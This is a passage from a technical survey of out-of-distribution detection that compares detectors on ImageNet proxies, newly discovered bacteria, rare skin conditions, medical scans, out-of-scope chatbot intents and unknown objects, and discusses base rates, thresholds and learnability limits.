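A cartoon may be easier to reject than a photograph of a new class simply because it is farther from the training data. To account for this, the researchers divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1k image. They measured distance using the internal representations of a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. They then fitted a line relating AUROC to distance for each dataset.

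For the energy score, the predicted values at a distance of zero were 86.2% for ImageNet-R and 76.7% for ImageNet-OOD. For maximum softmax probability, they were 80.4% and 79.1%, a difference within the margin of error. No real test image lies at a distance of zero, but the energy score's lines for the two datasets also stayed apart at the distances that occur in the data. The energy score was therefore better at flagging a known class in a new style than a new class at the same distance.

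For example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer and lowered its confidence only from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, the photograph scored higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images on all four detectors tested. Afterwards, it scored higher than 95.3% of them on softmax, but only 83.7% on energy and 61.4% on ReAct.

Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks had learned no classes, so an AUROC far from 50% could only come from how the images looked. The detectors tended to treat blurred images as unknown, and noisy images and ImageNet-R images as known. Their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to 50%, which suggests that its images resemble those of ImageNet-1k, at least in the properties that an untrained network picks up.

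In use, sensitivity to appearance leads detectors to reject some images that the classifier labels correctly. The table shows the share of *correctly classified* images that the system rejects when each threshold is set to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images. ViM is a detector that combines features and logits.

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet images | Damaged images (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
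|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

Softmax, maximum logit and energy discard about the same share of correct answers on ordinary images, but on damaged images softmax discards about half of them and the other two discard about two-thirds.

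### How much newer detectors gain on new classes

The next table gives the AUROC of several detectors, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The known inputs are ordinary ImageNet-1k images in the first two columns and sketches of the known classes in the last. A good detector should therefore score the sketches higher than the photographs of new classes. ASH-B simplifies the network's internal activations before computing a score.

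| Detector | OpenImage-O as unknown | ImageNet-OOD as unknown | Known sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

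ASH-B scores 5.5 points higher than softmax on OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source, but 0.3 points lower on ImageNet-OOD. None of the newer detectors that Yang and colleagues tested beat softmax by as much as one point there.

They looked for an explanation in the images on which the detectors disagreed most. ViM tended to reject pictures that resembled textures, and ASH-B those that resembled text. OpenImage-O appears to contain more of both.

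Some of the gains may have shrunk because ImageNet-OOD is harder, not because the source stayed the same. It is harder than OpenImage-O for every detector in the table, and Krumpl and colleagues found that detectors' results tend to converge on hard test sets. The last column is more direct evidence of sensitivity to appearance. Every detector scored below 50%, which means it usually rated a sketch of a known class as less familiar than a photograph of a new one. Softmax was the least affected.

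Even the small gain from the maximum logit does not come from recognising new classes. Yang and colleagues split the known images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong, and computed AUROC for each comparison.

| Comparison | Softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified known images against new classes | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Misclassified known images against new classes | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
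| Correctly classified against misclassified known images | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

The maximum logit is slightly worse than softmax at separating correctly classified images from new classes, but it gives higher scores to misclassified images from known classes. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, the first effect lowers the overall AUROC by about 0.5 points and the second raises it by about 1.7.

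This is better if the only aim is to find new classes, because the misclassified images do belong to known classes, but worse if the aim is to avoid wrong answers. When Yang and colleagues counted every misclassified input as one to reject, softmax scored 86.9% on ImageNet-OOD and the maximum logit scored 84.1%.

### Comparing open-set and OOD methods

Wang and colleagues tested open-set recognition methods on OOD benchmarks and OOD detection methods on open-set benchmarks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used six other datasets as unknowns. They also ran four open-set tests with withheld or added classes.

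Methods that did well on one kind of test generally did well on the other. With ordinary training, the maximum logit reached an average AUROC of 94.4% on the six other datasets and 90.3% on the open-set tests. ARPL+CS, a training method from open-set recognition, learns reference points far from all the known classes. Combined with the maximum logit, it raised the averages to 95.1% and 92.3%, so it also helped on the six other datasets.

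A detector called SEM was an exception. On a network trained with outlier exposure, it scored 97.2% on the six other datasets, where the source changed. On the three open-set tests for which it has results, where the classes were new, it scored only 32.6%, well below chance. Its overall average of 73.7% is far from both scores.

Activations inside the networks suggest why such a gap can arise. Wang and colleagues recorded the strongest activation at four stages of a ResNet-18. Images of withheld CIFAR-10 classes produced nearly the same activations as images of known classes in the early layers, and the activations diverged only in later layers. Activations for SVHN house numbers differed from those for known classes in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, then became more similar to them in later layers. A detector could therefore reject SVHN images without using anything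 the network had learned about classes.

For larger images, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark that tests semantic and covariate shift separately. The semantic part uses the Semantic Shift Benchmark, including its versions for birds, cars and aircraft. The covariate part uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. A high AUROC on the covariate part means that the detector flags the altered images, even though their classes are known.

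| Detector | ImageNet-C (covariate) | ImageNet-R (covariate) | SSB-easy (semantic) | SSB-hard (semantic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 64.6% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| Maximum logit | 67.9% | 86.7% | 80.3% | 75.1% |
| Energy | 68.1% | 87.0% | 79.8% | 75.0% |

Replacing softmax with the maximum logit adds 6.2 points on ImageNet-R and about 0.1 on each half of the semantic benchmark. Contamination may hide some of the difference on the semantic benchmark, but the pattern agrees with the ImageNet-OOD results.

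Wang and colleagues recommend the maximum logit and energy as the most reliable scores overall. On ImageNet, the evidence for this recommendation comes almost entirely from covariate shift. The small open-set tests support it more, since the maximum logit beat softmax by 1.4 points. ARPL+CS lost its advantage on the large benchmark, where ordinary training did better on both kinds of shift.

### Is "unusual" the same as "new"?

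In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better test sets can't fix this problem. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those in the training data, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a new class, so in their view both will make errors that changing the formula can't remove.

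Their simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network had never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats, because fur or four legs would be enough to tell a cat from a truck. As a result, its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats.

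The same gap appears in a problem with no neural network at all. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is new are

$$\frac{P(\text{new} \mid x)}{P(\text{known} \mid x)} \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{known})}$$

A method that models only the known data can estimate how likely an input is among known inputs, but not how likely it is among unknown ones. Li and colleagues consider known inputs that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown inputs that follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among known inputs. But 2 is about seven times as likely among unknown inputs as among known ones, while −2 is about 400 times as likely among known inputs as among unknown ones.

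A perfect model of the known data gives both values the same score, and ranking inputs by that score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating larger values as more likely to be new gives 92.1%, but only because that rule uses the direction in which the unknowns lie, which a developer with no unknown inputs doesn't know.

Real networks have a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues found that restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But finding those directions required unknown images, and the directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD worsened results on Textures and iNaturalist.

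They also trained a linear classifier on labelled features of known and unknown images to estimate the best result any detector could get from those features. This classifier also made errors. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5% short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, although the experiment only rules out better linear classifiers.

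Adding an "anything else" class to a classifier helps only if that class's training examples resemble the unknown inputs that come later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did poorly with hamsters and mice.

Two of their other examples are weaker. They report that detectors based on logits do no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures. But many of those images show zebras, a training class, so the classifier is often right to be confident. They also trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its detectors accepted over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting its examples is an error only if the goal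 is to flag a new source.

### Can the wrong question still give a useful answer?

A developer can accept most of this argument and still use a detector, because confidence and novelty are correlated even though they are different. The softmax detector rejected three-quarters of the ImageNet-OOD images while losing 18% of the correct answers on ordinary images. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the rejected images, but it may not be if the system has to act at once.

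The three-class example is also an extreme case. A network that must distinguish many dog breeds has to learn much finer features than one that only separates cats from trucks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training on many classes generally helps, but show that it doesn't remove the errors.

Another reply is that some users also want to detect covariate shift. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car's vision system trained only on daytime images. It should flag bicycles if they are a new class, but also night-time scenes, because it may perform worse on them even when every object is familiar. Users of such a system would count a high score on ImageNet-R as a success.

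Li and colleagues answer that many users would prefer a system that still classifies correctly after the change. A hospital that buys a new scanner, for example, wants correct diagnoses rather than a warning on every scan. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions can work against this goal. In their tests on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

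Whether a flag is useful often depends on whether the classifier would have been wrong. Wang and colleagues turn this into a measure called outlier-aware accuracy. At a given threshold, it counts the accepted images that the classifier labels correctly, $n_{\text{accept}}$, and the rejected images from the shifted dataset that it would have labelled wrongly, $n_{\text{reject}}$. It then divides by the total number of test images:

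$$\text{OAA} = \frac{n_{\text{accept}} + n_{\text{reject}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose a test has 60 ordinary photographs and 40 sketches of known classes. The system accepts 70 images and labels 63 of them correctly. Of the 30 it rejects, 12 are sketches that it would have mislabelled. The outlier-aware accuracy is $(63 + 12)/100 = 75\%$. A rejected sketch does not add to the score if the classifier would have labelled it correctly.

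Averaged over all thresholds, this measure was 66.1% for softmax, 65.8% for the maximum logit and 65.5% for energy. These differences are tiny, but they reverse the order of the three scores on ImageNet-R. The maximum logit is better at detecting that an image has changed, but it was no better at detecting the changes that lead to wrong answers.

### When only the class changes

Some detectors use no class labels, which saves the work of labelling. They learn what the training images look like and reject whatever looks different. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) tested these methods on unknowns that share nearly all their features with the known images.

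Facial expressions are the clearest example of what has been called an adjacent test. If "surprise" is withheld from training, the unknown images may include people who appear in the known images with a different expression. The camera, the background and the person don't distinguish the new images from the known ones.

Yang and colleagues first prove that failure is certain under ideal conditions. Suppose an image $x$ has two independent parts, such as the person's identity $x_1$ and their expression $x_2$. A network without labels has to learn from a substitute task $y_s$, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph. Suppose also that identity alone is enough for this task. The theory describes training as finding a representation $z$ that minimises

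$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y_s)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term penalises storing information, and the second rewards information that helps with the task. Storing the expression adds to the penalty and earns no reward, so the best representation that can still do the task has $I(x_2; z) = 0$. A detector that uses $z$ then has no way to tell a new expression from a known one. Choosing different expressions as the known classes doesn't help, because the task still doesn't need them.

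Real networks don't compress this perfectly, and identity and expression are not cleanly separate in a photograph, so we can't infer from the theorem how badly actual methods do.

To find out, Yang and colleagues randomly withheld a quarter of the classes in three datasets and repeated this with three different splits. The datasets cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. Yang and colleagues describe the task as new, although Ahmed and Courville also built their hound and spider tests by withholding similar classes. The table shows AUROC.

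| Method | Uses labelled training images? | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Yes | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR with Mahalanobis distance | No | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Rotation prediction with Mahalanobis distance | No | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Diffusion model that fills in hidden parts of an image | No | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, best of three scores for each dataset | No, but uses class names | 58.7% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

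SimCLR, which learns by matching altered copies of an image, did clearly better than chance on food, but the label-free methods were otherwise close to guessing. Yang and colleagues found that SimCLR gave strong results when the unknowns came from a very different dataset, so an ordinary far test would not have revealed the problem.

CLIPN, a version of CLIP adapted for rejection, beat the softmax baseline on cars and food. Its pre-training data included many captions that named car makes and models. Emotion words in the data were linked more loosely to faces, and one image captioned as angry showed a fist. Whether such a model performs well depends on whether its pre-training connected the class names to the features that matter.

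Labels helped, but the softmax baseline still accepted 88.2% of the withheld expressions at the usual threshold. The softmax, SimCLR and rotation networks also received images that were only 64 pixels wide, which probably made the fine differences between cars harder to learn.

Label-free detectors are still reasonable when adjacent unknowns are unlikely or harmless. Yang and colleagues give the example of a system that only has to tell whether a patient has any disease. If it mistakes a new disease for a familiar one, it still gives the right answer.

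### Matching the proxy to the claim

To support a claim that a system recognises new classes, a developer should take the known and unknown images from the same source. Withholding some classes from training allows this, as do ImageNet-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k for classifiers that are already trained. If the unknowns must come from a second dataset, it helps to test the detector on that dataset's images of known classes too. If it rejects those almost as often as the unknowns, it is mostly responding to the source.

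A developer who wants to claim that a system rejects anything unfamiliar should deliberately vary the source, style and resolution of the test images. The developer should report results for new classes separately from results for known classes with a new appearance, since a user may want the system to reject new classes but accept known ones that look different. In Wang and colleagues' results, the maximum logit would beat softmax by about three points on a simple average of ImageNet-R and SSB-hard, and a reader could easily mistake that for progress on new classes.

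## How well do proxies represent what a deployed classifier meets?

An ImageNet classifier could receive almost any image, so nobody can tell how closely NINCO or iNaturalist resembles the inputs it will receive. Developers in some narrower fields can expect certain kinds of unknown input, because biologists expect to keep discovering bacteria and dermatologists know which skin conditions are rare. These developers can choose a proxy that imitates those inputs, but they also need to estimate how often each kind will appear.

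### Bacteria discovered after a cut-off year

A classifier that identifies bacteria from fragments of DNA will often meet bacteria nobody has described. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to undescribed bacteria. They built a proxy from the order in which biologists discovered bacteria.

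The ten known classes are genera (groups of closely related species) that biologists discovered before 2011, such as *Salmonella* and *Streptococcus*. Sixty genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 were used as unknowns for tuning, and another sixty discovered later were used as unknowns for testing. The known test sequences came from genomes released in that same later period, so they are as recent as the unknown ones. Each input is a string of 250 DNA bases (A, C, G and T).

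Ren and colleagues first trained a generative model, which estimates how probable a sequence is. The estimate depended heavily on the share of G and C in the sequence, a general property that known and unknown genera can have in common. They then trained a second model on copies of the training sequences with random mutations. The mutations destroy patterns specific to the known genera but keep much of the overall composition. If $p(x)$ is the probability under the first model and $p_0(x)$ the probability under the second, the score is

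$$S(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Suppose a known sequence has log-probabilities of −340 and −348 under the two models, and an unknown one has −335 and −336. The first model assigns a higher probability to the unknown sequence, but that sequence's score, the difference between its two log-probabilities, is only 1, compared with 8 for the known sequence.

The table compares AUROC on the bacteria with AUROC on a common image test, Fashion-MNIST clothing against MNIST digits.

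| Detector | Clothing against digits | Known against later bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under one generative model | 8.9% | 62.6% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.4% | 63.4% |
| ODIN (adapted for DNA) | 75.2% | 69.7% |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 85.7% | 69.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 94.2% | 52.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 99.4% | 75.5% |

The Mahalanobis detector came second on the images and last on the bacteria, where it was barely better than chance. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because the new genera are scattered among the known ones in the bacterial family tree, whereas digits look nothing like clothes.

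The two periods of discovery also allow a check that most proxy tests don't, because the later genera can stand in for future inputs. The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 77.5% on the genera from 2011 to 2016, which Ren and colleagues had used to choose its settings, and 75.5% on the later ones. The average fell only slightly, but results for individual genera varied widely. The ensemble reached 91.0% on *Mucilaginibacter* and only 39.2% on *Aeromicrobium*.

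The proxy leaves out several things that a laboratory would meet. Ren and colleagues chose the genera with the most data, so the test contains few of the obscure bacteria that a new sample might hold. A real system with only ten known classes would also receive many other genera that biologists knew long before 2011. Human, plant or fungal DNA can also contaminate a sample. Ren and colleagues name this problem, but their test includes no such sequences. Biologists probably find common and easily grown bacteria first, so the genera still undiscovered may differ from those found after 2016.

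### Rare skin conditions

Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used rare skin conditions as the unknown classes. Their dataset had 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each were the known classes, and the other 199, some with a single case, made up about a fifth of the data. Known and unknown cases came from the same collection, so the main difference between them is the disease.

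Guha Roy and colleagues used the few examples of rare conditions that clinics usually have. They put 68 of the conditions in the training data, 66 in the tuning data and 65 in the test data, with no condition in more than one set. Their network has an extra output for each of the 68 training conditions, and it rejects a case when the total probability of these outputs is high.

This system had an AUROC of 79.4%, compared with 72.1% for maximum softmax probability without any rare cases and 72.9% for outlier exposure. AUROC increased with the number of rare conditions in training, from 73.1% with 17 to 77.4% with 34, and was still rising at 68. The best combination of five networks reached 83.0%.

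That overall figure mostly reflects the conditions that matter least, because dermatologists rated 577 of the 937 unknown test cases as low-risk and only 64 as high-risk. The combined networks did best on the high-risk cases, with an AUROC of 89.2%, but another system could do badly on them and still have a good average.

The test is harder than real use in one respect, because some of the rare cases in a clinic would have conditions that the network had trained on. It is easier in other respects, because Guha Roy and colleagues removed patients with more than one condition and focused on unseen diseases rather than on unusable photographs or pictures of something other than skin. A clinic's system would have to handle all of these.

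### Medical images at several distances

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) groups 14 datasets into three medical tests and evaluates 24 detectors on each. The classifier in the first test identifies dividing cells in tissue slides, the one in the second recognises surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and the one in the third distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy people.

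Each test has near and far unknowns. For the surgical classifier, the near sets show different instruments, including robotic ones, and the far sets show bowel polyps and eye surgery. For the brain classifier, the near sets include strokes and tumours, and the far sets show hearts and abdomens. Gutbrod and colleagues also count CT scans of the original patients as near, even though the diagnoses are the same, because they doubted that a classifier trained on MRI scans could interpret CT reliably.

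A third group contains known classes with a changed appearance, such as surgical images with smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag these too, because hospitals often lack the data to train a classifier to handle such changes. The table below shows AUROC for the near and far groups only.

| Detector | Tissue, near | Tissue, far | Surgery, near | Surgery, far | Brain, near | Brain, far |
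|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.9% | 80.9% | 50.2% | 32.5% | 53.5% | 78.5% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 84.5% | 40.2% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 69.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 90.2% | 55.4% | 37.8% | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 84.8% | 81.1% | 55.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 63.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

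In the surgical test, 19 of the 24 detectors did worse on the far unknowns than on the near ones. This may be partly because the classifier has a "no instrument" class. It gave this label to polyp images more confidently than to known images. If a polyp image contains no instrument, the label is arguably correct, and the far set, like a contaminated one, includes images that belong to a known class.

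The classifier makes a clearer error on the near sets. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on known images and 94% on images of robotic surgery.

Gutbrod and colleagues warn against concluding that the multi-layer version of Mahalanobis solves the problem, though it appears to. It separated one group of tissue slides almost perfectly when the species, cell type, scanner and institution had all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type had changed. The detector therefore relies heavily on differences between sources, which early layers capture well. Its layer weights were also set using other images from the near datasets, so its near scores are within-dataset scores of the kind that Lee and Kang found to be inflated.

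Detectors that use features generally did better on these medical images, while those that use logits or probabilities did better on ImageNet. A hospital that relied on ImageNet results would probably choose the wrong detector. The medical results aren't enough to choose one either, because the images come from research collections that are much cleaner than hospital data. For example, Gutbrod and colleagues dropped low-quality stroke scans and limited the known surgical images to those with at most one instrument. They also don't estimate how often a hospital would meet each kind of unknown.

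### Requests that a chatbot doesn't support

A bank's chatbot has a list of actions it can perform, called intents, such as paying a bill. Customers don't know the list, so they also ask for things that aren't on it. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, which has 150 intents in ten domains and 1,200 out-of-scope queries, 1,000 of them for testing.

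Paid online workers wrote the queries. Some of the out-of-scope ones were failed attempts to write a query for a supported intent, and others were written in response to prompts about topics on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

BERT, an early language model, labelled 96.2% of supported queries correctly but caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones with a confidence threshold. No system that Larson and colleagues tried caught more than 66%.

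Larson and colleagues say the out-of-scope queries are often similar in topic to the supported ones. This may be true for an assistant that covers all ten domains, but it isn't true for a bank's assistant. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues examined 100 of these queries in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) and found only four about banking and none about credit cards.

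They built a closer proxy by withholding intents from a single domain. For instance, a banking assistant might support "pay bill" but not "bill due". The table shows results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, after training on five examples of each supported intent. Recall is the share of unsupported requests that the system detects.

| Assistant | Recall, requests from the same domain | Recall, CLINC150 queries | Accuracy on supported requests, same-domain test | Accuracy on supported requests, CLINC150 test |
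|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 10 intents | 78.4% | 97.0% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Credit cards, 10 intents | 86.8% | 96.7% | 64.5% | 81.2% |
| Banking, 50 intents | 83.1% | 93.9% | 43.0% | 62.1% |

Recall alone understates the difference, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the system separately for each test, and in two of the three cases the version tuned for the same-domain test also handled far fewer supported requests correctly. They checked whether the system was simply matching words by hiding the words shared by each pair of intents it confused, but most of the mistakes remained.

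The withheld intents are not a random sample of customer requests either. For the two smaller assistants, Zhang and colleagues chose intents because they were easy to confuse with supported ones. Real requests may lie somewhere between the two proxies, but finding out where would require a bank's own records.

Newer language models catch more of the original out-of-scope queries. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of intents and no training examples. It caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries, compared with 58.1% for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the full dataset. Its accuracy on supported queries was lower, at 89.2% against 96.0%. The test used only CLINC150's own queries, so the gain may not extend to unsupported requests from the same domain. The queries have also been public since 2019, so the model may have seen them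 in training.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) combines both kinds of system by sending a query to a language model only when a classifier that needs less compute is uncertain. The language model then picks one of the classifier's top few intents or rejects the query. It learns to reject from supported queries paired with lists that omit the correct intent, so it needs no out-of-scope data. These pairs imitate a missing intent more closely than random Quora questions would. But a query that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence never reaches the language model, and same-domain requests tend to cause such mistakes.

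Real requests also depend on earlier turns in the conversation. CLINC150 consists of single queries, while *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) includes earlier turns in the prompt. A proxy made of single queries can't test how well a system uses those turns.

### Unknown objects in a scene

An object detector locates and labels objects, so it can fail on an unknown object either by giving it a known label or by missing it. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that the usual benchmark measures neither failure properly.

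That benchmark trains detectors on Pascal-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, or BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. It takes its unknowns from two other photograph collections, COCO and OpenImages, and counts every box in those images as an error. But some of the images contain people and dining tables, which are known classes. A standard detector trained on driving scenes also drew no boxes in 59% of the OpenImages photographs, and the benchmark's AUROC excludes these.

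Suppose a test contains 100 unknown objects. The system misses 60, flags 30 as unknown and gives the other 10 a known label. It has flagged only 30% of the unknown objects, even though wrongly accepting 25% of the 40 it found may look tolerable. Montoya and colleagues therefore report both how many unknown objects a system finds and what share of them it mistakes for known ones.

They also removed the overlapping images by hand and sorted the rest. For Pascal-VOC, the near unknowns include foxes, leopards and laptops, which resemble its dogs, cats and televisions. The far sets contain objects with no such counterpart. The unknowns for the driving scenes form a "farther" group because an image model placed them farther from their training data.

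Detectors overlooked far and farther objects more often than near ones, but they mistook near objects for known classes more often. The usual ordering of near as hard and far as easy therefore holds only for mislabeling. A car that overlooks an unfamiliar object in the road may be in as much danger as one that mislabels it.

The farther group has a different set of known classes from the other two, so a difference in results could come from the training data as well as the distance. The benchmark also keeps known and unknown objects in separate images, but a photo of a real street can show a loose horse and several cars together.

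### The mixture of unknowns

Even when a proxy contains the right kinds of unknown, it may contain them in the wrong proportions. Let $w$ be the share of unknown inputs that are near. With a fixed threshold, the overall share that the system accepts is

$$\text{FPR} = w\,\text{FPR}_{\text{near}} + (1-w)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{far}}$$

Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 60% of near unknowns and 5% of far ones. If nine in ten unknowns are far, it accepts $0.1 \times 60 + 0.9 \times 5 = 10.5\%$ overall. If nine in ten are near, the same detector accepts 54.5%, more than five times as many.

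Which detector is better can also depend on the mixture of near and far unknowns. A second detector that accepts 50% of near unknowns and 20% of far ones would be worse than the first if fewer than 60% of the unknowns were near, and better if more were. Taking a plain average of the near and far results assumes that half the unknowns are of each kind, even if there is no evidence for that split.

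In tests, the smaller banking assistant missed 3.0% of CLINC150's queries and 21.6% of the unsupported banking requests. If four in five unsupported requests at a real bank concerned banking, it would miss about 17.9% of all unsupported requests, almost six times its miss rate on CLINC150.

### How common unknown inputs are

AUROC and FPR@95 don't change with the share of inputs that are unknown, but the share of rejected inputs that are unknown does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unknown, and a detector accepts 95% of known inputs and 20% of unknown ones. It rejects 495 known inputs and 80 unknown ones, so only about 14% of the inputs it rejects are unknown.

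In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unknown and $r$ is the share of known inputs that the detector rejects, the share of rejections that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR}) + (1-\pi)\,r}$$

The next table applies the same imaginary detector to other shares. Rare conditions made up about 20% of the dermatology data but 44% of the test set, and 70% is the middle of the range that Ren and colleagues cite for bacteria.

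| Share of inputs that are unknown | Rejections per 10,000 inputs | Rejected inputs that are unknown | Accepted inputs that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 575 | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| 44% | 3,800 | 92.6% | 14.2% |
| 70% | 5,750 | 97.4% | 32.9% |

When unknowns are rare, most rejections are false alarms. Rejections are reliable when unknowns are common, but acceptances are not. If 70% of inputs were unknown, a third of the bacteria that the system accepted as known would be new.

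The same calculation changes how the two chatbot classifiers compare. Rodrigues and Vas report F1, which combines recall with the share of rejections that are correct. From their figures, Claude rejected about 3.5% of supported queries and RoBERTa only about 0.2%. Out-of-scope queries made up 18% of the test, but if they made up 1% of real traffic, about 20% of Claude's rejections would be correct, compared with about 71% of RoBERTa's. Claude would still catch many more of the unsupported requests. Larson and colleagues consider catching those requests more important than avoiding wrong rejections, since a customer whose request is wrongly rejected can try again.

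The best threshold depends on both these costs and the share of unknowns. Guha Roy and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to any wrong diagnosis, including one for an unknown condition, and 0.5 to rejecting a known condition. On their test, the total cost was lowest when the system caught 92% of the unknowns, but the test had more than twice the original share of rare conditions.

The better threshold can depend on the share of unknown cases. In an invented example, a strict threshold misses 10% of unknown cases and rejects 40% of known ones, while a lenient one misses 40% and rejects 10%. The example ignores mistakes between known conditions and counts a missed unknown case as a loss of 1 and a rejected known case as a loss of 0.5. If 44% of cases are unknown, the strict threshold has the lower average loss, 0.156 against 0.204. If 20% are unknown, the lenient one does, 0.12 against 0.18. A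 clinic that copied the threshold from the test could therefore end up with the worse one.

### Can any detector come with a guarantee?

Without limits on what the unknowns may be, no method that trains only on known inputs can guarantee a good detector. This is the central result of *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which develops work that Fang and colleagues began in 2022. A developer who trains only on known inputs therefore cannot avoid choosing a proxy by using a detector that provably works on any unknown.

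Li and colleagues give an example in which a rule chosen for one set of unknown inputs fails on another. Known inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unknown ones follow a normal distribution centred on 2. If the two are equally common, the best rule rejects everything above 1 and accepts 15.9% of the unknowns. If the unknowns were centred on −2 instead, that rule would accept 99.9% of them, although the training data would be the same.

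The best threshold depends on how common unknown inputs are, as well as where they lie. If the unknowns were centred on 2 but made up only 1% of inputs, the best threshold would rise from 1 to about 3.3. Known training inputs contain no information about the share of unknowns.

The theory turns this into a condition. Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the error rates of a rule $h$ on known and unknown inputs, and let $R(h)$ be its overall error rate when a share $\pi$ of inputs is unknown. A guarantee that holds for every share requires

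$$\inf_h R(h) = (1-\pi)\,\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\,\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $\inf$ means the lowest error rate that any available rule can reach or approach. In other words, it must be possible to do as well as possible on known and unknown inputs at once. In the example, accepting everything makes no errors on known inputs and rejecting everything makes none on unknown ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But the two distributions overlap, so every rule makes some errors and the left-hand side is above zero. The condition fails.

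Assuming that known and unknown inputs never overlap can restore the guarantee, but only if the method can also learn a suitable rule. For one setting without overlap, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* proves that a guarantee exists exactly when the method can choose from every possible rule, except possibly the rule that rejects every input.

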